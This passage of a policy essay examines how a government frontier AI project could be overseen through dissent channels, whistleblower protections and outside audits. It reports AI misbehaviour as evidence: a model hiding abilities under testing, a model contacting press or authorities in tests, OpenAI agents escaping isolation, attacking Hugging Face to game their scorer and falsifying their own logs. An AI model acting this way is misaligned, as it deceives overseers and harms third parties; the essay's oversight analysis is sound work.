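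Placing the chips in several countries would make a seizure harder but theft easier. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A multinational AI project would therefore have to enforce the same security rules on every partner and contractor, including inspections by people from the other member states.

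## Dissent and whistleblower channels

Boards and inspectors can act only on what they know, and the first person to notice that a model is hiding its abilities will probably be an engineer several levels below them. She can object through a dissent channel, an internal procedure for contesting a decision and receiving a reasoned answer. If her managers are the problem, she may have to become a whistleblower and report it outside her chain of command. A project needs to make both routes safe.

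### Recording a dissent or resolving it

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent from those that must resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel is close to the first kind. Diplomats can use it to send objections to the department's leaders, who must reply but need not have anyone independent examine the question. In July 2021, about two dozen officials at the Kabul embassy used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. The secretary of state read their message, and Kabul fell the next month, though a month may have been too short for any procedure to help.

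The NRC has a procedure that requires an investigation and a decision, called the Differing Professional Opinions (DPO) process. In its current directive, NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee normally discusses her objection with managers first. She then files a form describing the agency's position, her own view and the likely consequences if the agency ignores it.
2. A programme manager screens the form within ten business days and may try to settle the dispute informally.
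3. If that fails, a panel of usually three people examines it. One comes from a list the employee can supply. The members should have no authority over her and, where possible, no part in the decision she is contesting.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, which makes it harder to answer an easier question than the one she asked. It has 75 business days to report.
5. A senior manager, normally the director of the office that produced the disputed document, decides within 30 business days and gives written reasons.
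6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

Step five is the weak point because the panel's report does not bind the director, who is ruling on a complaint about his own office. Hastings-Woodhouse describes resolution channels as aiming for consensus, but the NRC can reject an objection and still require the employee to carry out the decision. A frontier project should send the panel's report to the board and the director at the same time, so that he cannot reject it without the board's knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing panel members from the internal audit team. These members would be independent of the engineers, but at least one would need to know how to train a model.

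An NRC employee who fears exposure can give an unsigned form to a manager or the programme manager, who files it as her surrogate and relays questions and answers. Her filing is then confidential but not anonymous, because the surrogate knows who she is. The NRC does not accept fully anonymous filings and warns that it cannot always protect an employee's identity. In an AI team of six, the person she is complaining about might still identify her. The panel could reduce that risk by interviewing the whole team.

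The appeal was a relatively late addition. A review panel recommended it, along with steps to reduce the fear of retaliation, in slides published by NRC (2002). Contractors can file a differing professional opinion (DPO) but still cannot appeal. This would matter more in a frontier AI project, where contractors might do most of the model training.

### Too slow for a model in training

The NRC aims to decide a case in 135 business days and an appeal in 77. With the 15 days for filing the appeal, the total is 227 business days, or about ten and a half months. If effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, it grows more than tenfold in that time, so the project could have replaced the model in question before the appeal is decided.

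Even a nuclear dispute can move faster than the process for handling differing professional opinions (DPOs). After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the owner asked to run the reactor for up to 62 days with only one emergency generator available. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval. Under today's targets, a decision would take about six months. The directive allows faster handling of urgent cases but sets no shorter deadline for them.

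A frontier project could give a panel five working days to review a dispute about a model in training or internal use. An engineer who feared immediate harm would not have to wait for the panel if she had the right to halt the run.

The DPO process also covers only settled positions. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) explains that NRC staff who disagree with a draft use a separate non-concurrence process. An AI project needs this earlier step at every checkpoint, with the engineer's objection attached to the safety case before the board votes. These records can also help outsiders later, since legislators can't request objections that staff only made aloud. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) gave the NRC 15 days to hand over non-concurrences and other records related to its wholesale revision of nuclear rules.

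### What happened to people who objected

The fullest evidence comes from an internal study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the dissent programmes for many years. NRC released it in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 1994 survey, only 25% of staff thought the climate for using the process was favourable, and some called filing "suicidal to your career". By 2015, 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the agency, up from 45% in 1998.

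People who feel safe speaking up in a meeting may still avoid a formal filing. In 2015, about 62% of employees said they would use one of the two formal processes, and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82% feared negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all employees. About a third of staff believed that using the processes damaged careers, and about half did not know.

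Their fear had some basis. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general checked complaints that managers had lowered the performance ratings of people who filed non-concurrences. In several cases a rating had fallen just after the filing, although the auditors could not show that the filing had caused it. Many people who had used the processes also reported bad consequences, such as exclusion from work. The groups surveyed were small, and the NRC blacked out the figures to protect respondents' identities.

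Pedersen's study found only about five official reports of reprisal in three years, but the NRC had no central count, and two offices might have counted the same case. Retaliation may have been rare, or victims may not have trusted anyone with a complaint. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, took the more critical view in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). Pedersen's study found no conclusive evidence of widespread reprisal.

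Managers' own experience is a poor guide to whether dissent channels work. In a 2020 survey by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, to which 76% of staff responded, people without supervisory duties rated the dissent processes significantly lower than the agency average, while senior and middle managers rated them far higher.

These surveys also describe the agency when it was more independent than it is now. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* quotes an Energy Department official telling colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". If he was right, an appeal to the commissioners is less useful than it was. The White House has also proposed cutting the NRC inspector general's budget by 24.2%, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

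The NRC does police private companies for a "chilled work environment", in which workers are afraid to raise concerns. NRC (2026) announced a formal letter to the nuclear company Holtec after inspectors found one there. A frontier project would need outside inspectors to make the same kind of check.

### A contractor with a classified concern

Suppose an engineer works for a company that trains models for the project. She discovers that a new model does worse on weapons tests when it can tell that it is being tested, and that her manager left this out of the safety case. The evidence is classified. She has a security clearance but is not a federal employee. Her protection depends heavily on who employs her and which agency runs the project:

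| Position | Main protection | Who decides a retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employee outside intelligence | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, strengthened in 2012 | The Office of Special Counsel investigates, the Merit Systems Protection Board rules, and a court can review the ruling |
| Contractor outside intelligence | Two contractor statutes, one for defence and one for most civilian agencies | An inspector general investigates and the agency head decides. The contractor can then sue |
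| Employee or contractor in intelligence | A 2012 presidential directive and later statutes | An inspector general investigates, and a panel of three inspectors general may review the case. The agency head has the last word |

A contractor's employee would normally report a concern to her supervisor first. The contractor statutes protect a report to a company official whose job includes investigating or correcting misconduct, and her immediate manager may not qualify. She would be safer writing to the compliance office as well, on a classified system. If the company fires her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. If the agency head then refuses to help or does nothing, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

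But those statutes exclude contractors working for an intelligence agency. The Energy Department has its own intelligence office, and if leaders moved the project into it, the engineer could lose her chance to take a case to a jury, even if her job stayed the same.

The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, has called it "untested" whether the law protects them when they use a dissent channel, Hastings-Woodhouse reports. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants Congress to write that protection into the law. In 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told employees in training that they could take retaliation complaints to the Labor Department under a nuclear safety law. It removed that advice two years later because the law was unsettled.

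If the compliance office ignores her, the engineer can go to an inspector general, who can lawfully receive classified evidence. If she works in an intelligence agency, a 1998 law lets her report an "urgent concern" meant for Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law doesn't count differences of opinion about public policy as urgent concerns, and an agency lawyer might argue that a dispute over how far to trust a test is such a difference.

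The 1998 law did not ban retaliation. President Obama banned it for intelligence employees by directive in 2012, and Congress extended protection to contractors in 2018. If the engineer loses, she still generally cannot go to court, and the head of the agency she complained about has the final say.

Managers can also punish a whistleblower without firing her by revoking her security clearance, which bars her from classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court barred the Merit Systems Protection Board from reviewing the reasons for clearance revocations, and courts have mostly declined to review them too. Intelligence rules forbid revoking a clearance in retaliation, but appeals usually stay inside the executive branch.

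Her third route is Congress. The contractor statutes protect her if she reports to a member or committee, but they do not authorise her to give classified information to a staff member who lacks clearance. In an intelligence agency, she is expected to go through the inspector general, or at least to follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

That system nearly failed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed and a public dispute followed. Forethought wants to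 reform the rules for national security staff so that whistleblowers can speak to Congress.

Going to the press is the riskiest route for a whistleblower. A federal employee may tell a journalist about a serious danger if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. The contractor whistleblower statutes do not protect disclosures to the press. If an engineer gives a journalist classified test results, prosecutors can charge her under the Espionage Act, and she cannot use the public interest as a defense. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for giving a news site one classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

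### Weaker protection for civil servants

Federal employees have lost some of their protection since January 2025. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board then lacked a quorum from April to October 2025. Its administrative judges continued to issue initial decisions, but nobody could rule on appeals to the full board. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot shield future members from dismissal.

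A rule that the Office of Personnel Management finalized in February 2026 may matter more to a frontier project. It allows the president to move an estimated 50,000 federal jobs that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. People in these jobs can no longer appeal a dismissal to the board. The Office of Special Counsel also does not protect them from retaliation, so their own agencies would enforce the ban on it.

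A government could plausibly decide that a head of evaluations who sets pause thresholds influences policy. She might then depend on the project's leaders to investigate whether they had punished her. The NRC's DPO process similarly excludes a small group of appointees with confidential or policy-making jobs. The statute that creates a frontier project should expressly exempt its safety staff from both exclusions.

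### "Substantial and specific danger"

The engineer has found a danger rather than a crime or a waste of money, and the employee and contractor statutes protect reports of a danger only if it is "substantial and specific". In the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who told a newspaper that understaffing threatened public safety, the federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

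A report of a cracked pipe is likely to meet this test, because an inspector can say where the pipe may burst and how many people live nearby. The engineer knows only that a model may be hiding its abilities. The model might never cause harm, or it might cause harm two years later when another agency is using it, and experts would disagree about the odds. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will help someone kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but a judge could still reasonably call the danger speculative.

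Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Existing laws already protect whistleblowers who are mistaken about the facts, provided they reasonably believe that the facts show a substantial and specific danger. The proposal would remove the requirement to believe that the danger is specific.

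Critics could object that almost any disagreement about AI safety would then qualify, and that managers could never discipline a persistent complainer. This objection is fair if the test covers every audience, but much weaker if the looser test applies only to disclosures to cleared recipients, such as the board or an inspector general, who can dismiss a poor complaint without harming secrecy. The wording would also exclude publishing a recipe for a weapon, because that would make a catastrophe more likely.

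### The new AI whistleblower laws

Legislators have written new protections for AI workers, mostly with companies in mind:

| Measure | What it offers | Does it reach government staff? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Protection for employees and contractors who report AI dangers, legal violations or security gaps. Claims go to the Labor Department and then to court | It would help a contractor's staff, but probably not federal employees |
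| SB 53 (California) | Protection for safety staff at frontier developers, and an anonymous internal channel at the largest ones | No, though it may cover a California company's employees who work on a federal contract |
| AI Office reporting tool (EU) | An encrypted, anonymous way to report breaches of the EU's AI Act | Anyone with relevant information can use it, but the act excludes military and national security AI |

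Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress does not enact it. The bill would cover a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, so it keeps the wording that would be a problem for the engineer.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar test. It protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network technician who happened to see a model copying files might not be covered. The law's best feature is that it requires the largest developers to give the person who reported a concern an update every month. A government project could easily copy that requirement.

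The European Commission's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. Anonymous reporters can use it to answer follow-up questions, which helps when their first message leaves out something important. In August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules, which cover public and private employees, began to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Those rules leave national protections for classified information in place, so they would do little to protect staff on a secret state project.

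### Trailblazer

A case at the National Security Agency (NSA) tested these channels in practice. Around 2000, the agency began planning Trailblazer, a system for finding useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. Several of its specialists had already built a much cheaper prototype called ThinThread, which used encryption to protect Americans' identities. The agency chose Trailblazer and gave most of the work to contractors.

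William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, who had worked on the rival system, ThinThread, thought the decision wasteful and harmful to intelligence gathering. Their stake in ThinThread was a reason for an investigator to check their claims carefully. They raised their objections inside the NSA and with Diane Roark, who oversaw the agency for the House intelligence committee. In September 2002, after the three had retired, they and Roark complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, supplied evidence.

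In December 2004, the inspector general's auditors largely supported them. They found that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently and might end up with a less capable system that took longer and cost more. But the audit had taken more than two years and the report was classified. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer only in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion on it.

Drake contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. He maintains that he gave her no classified information. In 2007, FBI agents investigating a different leak, about warrantless surveillance, searched the homes of all five. Prosecutors charged only Drake, indicting him in 2010 on ten felony counts, some under the Espionage Act, that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a computer, and received a year's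 probation. By then he had lost his government career and was working in an Apple store.

John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had helped expose the complainants' identities to investigators, though the office was supposed to protect complainants. The complainants had used lawful routes and were largely right, but their complaint changed little. The inspector general could report the waste but could not stop the spending, and no deadline forced the NSA to answer the findings in front of people who could stop it.

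### Leaks, false alarms and silence

A government has good reasons to worry about making complaints easier. Each additional person who hears a secret could leak it. A file of safety complaints would also be valuable to a spy, because it would contain engineers' own descriptions of the project's weaknesses. The project should guard that file as closely as the model's weights.

Distrust of official channels is also a security risk, because it may lead people to use unofficial ones. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge number of classified files in 2013. He later cited Drake's treatment as a reason for not relying on internal channels. Officials dispute how seriously he tried them, and a better channel might not have stopped him. But he took far more files than he needed to expose the surveillance of Americans. An inspector general could have examined a complaint about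 that surveillance without any files leaving the government.

A project can afford to investigate false alarms if a complaint does not by itself stop work. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 people on a project of 2,000 file dissents in a year, and a three-person panel spends two weeks on each. The reviews take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff. If only two of the 40 dissents are right, the project pays five salaries for two valid warnings about a technology that could kill people on a large scale. The cost would have to be many times higher before the project would be better off without the dissents.

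A saboteur could still file complaints to waste experts' time. The NRC sensibly refuses to reopen an issue without significant new information. It also tells panels to ignore the filer's possible motives. If a spy correctly reports a faulty monitor, the monitor still needs fixing. The project can investigate the spy separately, through people who have no say over the complaint.

### Could an AI system raise the alarm?

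Forethought proposes that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour by AI systems to outside overseers, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. AI agents often write out their reasoning and leave records, so another system can check far more of their work than people could. Automatic flagging would be especially useful if AI had replaced the officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

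Having a separate monitor report apparent wrongdoing to a fixed list of recipients is safer than letting a working model decide whom to contact. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about apparent wrongdoing when testers gave it the means and told it to act boldly. A model can misread a situation, and an enemy could plant false evidence to make the model send secrets to strangers.

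Even a good monitor needs people to sort real warnings from false alarms. The project's leaders could also retrain it to overlook their own requests. Changes to the monitor should therefore require the board's approval, and human staff should keep their own channels for reporting concerns.

### Setting up the channels

A statute for a frontier project could require the following before training begins:

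1. Staff can consult independent lawyers who already hold the right clearances. The project pays them but cannot choose, dismiss or question them about a client. Without such a lawyer, the engineer might break the law simply by asking whether her report was legal.
2. She can report to the board, a special inspector general, GAO or named staff on the responsible congressional committees. She may choose any of them first, and each has a secure room and a classified address. If one recipient sits on the complaint, she can go to the next without permission.
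3. The recipient acknowledges a report within one working day. For a model in training or use, a panel replies with reasons within five working days, and for other matters within 30. A missed deadline sends the file automatically to the board and the committees.
4. Contractors and subcontractors have the same rights as employees, including the appeal, even if the project belongs to an intelligence agency. A judge with a clearance hears retaliation claims, including claims about a lost clearance, and can restore the person's pay and job while the case continues.
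5. One office outside the project counts every dissent, late reply and retaliation complaint, and publishes the totals each year. NRC has published yearly counts of its filings, but Harrison warns that filings can rise or fall for good reasons or bad ones. The office should therefore also publish how many objections changed a decision, and run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had a concern they did not report.

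## Verification by outside evaluators and auditors

Complaint channels work only if somebody notices a problem and decides to report it. External verification, in which people or devices outside the leaders' control check the project's claims, can also catch problems that nobody has reported. Human checkers may evaluate a model, audit whether the project kept a commitment, or investigate an incident. Politicians and companies often call all three auditing, which lets a project that has allowed one kind of check take credit for the others.

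If a risk-reduction plan requires a simulated network attack every month, an outside evaluator can run the attack and find, for example, that the model completes 12 of the 20 stages. She learns what the model can do today, but not whether staff skipped the test in March. An auditor could learn that from the logs. If the model later breaks into a hospital's computers, an investigator will need evidence that the evaluator and the auditor had no reason to request.

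| | Evaluating a model | Auditing a commitment | Investigating an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The current version, with and without its safeguards | Enough to confirm that staff tested the version they use | The exact version involved, in working order |
| Records | Training details that help her design hard tests | Test logs, decisions, access lists and waivers | Complete logs from before, during and after the event |
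| Staff | Engineers who can explain how to get the best out of the model | Private interviews, including with junior staff | Everyone who built, ran or monitored the model |
| Premises | A secure room, if the model is secret | Offices and data centres, to compare with the records | The site, before anyone changes the evidence |
| Conclusion it can support | This version showed, or did not show, an ability in these tests | The project kept, or broke, this promise in this period | This is what happened, and these are the likely causes |

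An evaluation can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute tested an OpenAI model's safeguards and took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that would let users get round them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

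*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy, which is whether following it would keep the risks acceptable. A project that set its pause threshold far too high could therefore pass a compliance review every year. Judging adequacy takes more than checking records. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees.

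### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much to trust an audit's conclusion, since two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the audited organisation, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

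This is a problem for a state project, because deception is the main thing an outsider would need to rule out. A government could require level 2 now and design its data centres and logs so that later auditors can verify more. Adding trustworthy logs after two years of training would be much harder and would leave those two years unexamined.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when an assumption behind them no longer holds, much as a safety case lapses when a model gains new access. Otherwise the project's leaders could keep citing a favourable report about a system that has since changed.

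Homewood and colleagues break a compliance review into six choices and describe three versions of each:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | The accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | The accounting firm and experts in each field |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Evidence of daily practice and technical systems as well |
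| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of controls | Turn it into a full list of controls |
| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key outsiders | A public summary, with details for key outsiders |
| Effect of a failure | Nothing waits | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until the key areas comply |
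| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

A control is a specific measure that a reviewer can check. For example, "staff will protect the weights" could be rewritten as "the security officer compares the access list with the staff list every Monday and removes anyone who has left". The reviewer can then ask for the 52 dated comparisons from the past year.

The minimalist review would do little for a frontier project, because an organisation chart doesn't show whether a test was skipped. Even the comprehensive review is too slow, because a yearly review, like a yearly waiver, can miss most of the models built in between. A government should therefore require a review before each checkpoint and pay for a yearly review of the whole organisation.

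Some evidence suggests that such reviews change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite studies in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and others in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. Those studies come from fields other than AI, and staff on a secret project may have more to fear from being candid.

### A sample of 300 records

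An auditor can rarely read everything. Suppose a project creates 100,000 records in a year, such as test logs and approvals, and 1,000 of them (1%) show a breach. If she reads 300 at random, the chance that none of them shows a breach is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The calculation requires every record to have the same chance of selection. If the project picks the 300 records, it can take them all from the 99,000 clean ones, and the auditor will find no breaches. A larger sample would not help, because the project could hand over as many as 99,000 records without including a breach.

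The project can also spoil a random draw by tampering with the list beforehand:

| What the auditor examines | Chance that the 300 records include a breach |
|---|---|
| A random sample when 1% of records show a breach | 95% |
| A random sample after the project has removed 900 of the 1,000 breaches | 26% |
| A random sample when only one record in 100,000 shows a breach | 0.3% |
| 300 records that the project chose | As low as the project likes |

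These are the chances that the auditor's sample includes a breach, which she still has to recognise. If she misses half of the breaches she reads, her 95% chance of catching one falls to about 78%.

An auditor can protect her sample of the project's records by having the project fix a complete, numbered list of them before she chooses which numbers to inspect. She should also test whether the list is complete by starting from evidence that the project's record-keepers do not control and looking for the matching records. For instance, the electricity company's readings might show a week of heavy computing for which there is no training log.

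Random sampling detects habits well but often misses rare events. The only important record in 100,000 may be the one that shows a single unauthorised copy of the weights, so the auditor also needs the right to search for particular events herself.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerns OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July 2026, some of these agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI.

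They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

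The investigators had good access to records. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they questioned nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack.

The choice of records nearly limited what the investigators could conclude. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. That is a sensible way to find attackers, but it cannot show what share of the agents took part. The investigators noted the gap, and OpenAI invited them back to examine 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To test this larger set, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded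 that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The agents had learned to falsify their own records, which is more worrying for future auditors. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An honest project could therefore give an auditor false logs without knowing it. The logs should go to a separate system the models cannot reach.

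The investigation covered only seven questions, which OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on. It left out much that a board would want to know, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. There was also so much data that the investigators had to have AI agents read most of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

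OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its decisions during drafting. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who could return without an invitation would have had less reason to worry.

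In an online discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after US transport accidents, when it can legally demand evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a milder proposal, in which companies log incidents and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious. For a state project, the legal power to demand evidence is better, because officials could otherwise refuse to agree on any questions.

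### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and the White House accord later that month encouraged the use of outside auditors. The two companies then took different steps.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

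In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the access that its own risk teams have. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of its models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

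Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and offered it access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyse the inner workings of models.

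In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the staff's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The four evaluators will assess models and tests, but none will audit whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that could cover every model in a secret state project.

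Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes interviews less useful for finding out what the records omit. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. A project should state in writing what staff may tell auditors, and treat anything they say within those limits as a protected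 disclosure.

### Which of these checks would reach a government project

None of the company arrangements would automatically continue if the government took over the work. The companies made the pledges, and officials could classify a model and exclude every evaluator without a security clearance. An agency could hire the same evaluators, but it would then be choosing its own examiners, as the companies do now.

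State laws would not fill the gap. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of large developers from 2030, but the version enacted in 2025 instead requires them to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. A stricter Illinois bill from the same year, HB 3506, would have required developers to hire an auditor every year to report whether they had followed their own safety protocols, which is what an auditor should check. But a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress allows it. A state might be able to apply a general law on AI developers to a contractor, though the government would probably argue that auditing a classified project interferes with federal work.

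Federal rules focus on companies too. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can volunteer their models for classified tests of cyber abilities. CityNews reports that some proposals now before Congress would require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. Such a bill should explicitly cover federal agencies and their contractors, because a court might otherwise read "developer" to mean only a company.

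### When a state audits itself

An outside auditor of a company can belong to the government. If the government runs the project, an auditor from the same government may report to the same president. The candidates differ in how far they escape this problem:

| Possible auditor | Independence from the project | Skill | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute | Low. It usually belongs to the executive | High for testing models, lower for auditing records | Good for cleared staff |
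| Federally funded research centre | Low to moderate. It does not need AI companies' money, but an agency sponsors it | High in cybersecurity, less proven on frontier AI | Very good. It already has secure buildings and cleared staff |
| Legislative auditor, such as GAO | High. It works for Congress | High for records, with few frontier AI specialists | Good, though the executive can withhold some intelligence |
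| Private auditor with clearances | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can be very high | The government grants the clearances and can revoke them |
| Allied government | High towards the president, but it has interests of its own | High in a few countries | Limited to what the project agrees to share |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has yet audited a state frontier project. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a fellow's proposal to use research centres as evaluators. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to set the secret threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, and its director decides which models have crossed it. Nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Under the proposal, centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would run the tests and report each model as above the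 threshold, not above it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

Research centres suit that job because AI companies do not fund them and so cannot punish them for an unwelcome result. The argument largely reverses for a state project, because the government would fund both the project and its evaluators. The Pentagon sponsors the four centres in the proposal, and most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded research centres. If the project grew out of the Genesis Mission, one laboratory might be checking the work of another with the same sponsor.

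The "undetermined" result is worth copying because it lets testers say when their evidence is weak. At a checkpoint, it should count as a failure, like any other result that nobody can interpret.

No single body in the table has everything an audit needs, so a statute could combine them. GAO would lead the audit, choose the records and report to Congress. It would hire private evaluators for their knowledge of models, and they would work in a research centre's secure rooms. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise recommends building technical skill in both the executive and the legislature. Forethought also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow their written rules, since one group may notice an error or a hidden loyalty in a model that another misses.

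Clearances would remain a weak point, because the executive could delay or revoke them and courts rarely review its reasons. The statute could set a deadline, such as 30 days, for clearing an auditor. If officials missed it, or revoked a clearance during an audit, the project would receive no new permissions until a replacement chosen by GAO started work.

### How officials misled the overseer of Robodebt

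An independent overseer can end up protecting the programme it examines. From 2015, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used automated income averaging to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. If a recipient earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. The government could then demand back benefits she had properly received while out of work. By 2019 it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people.

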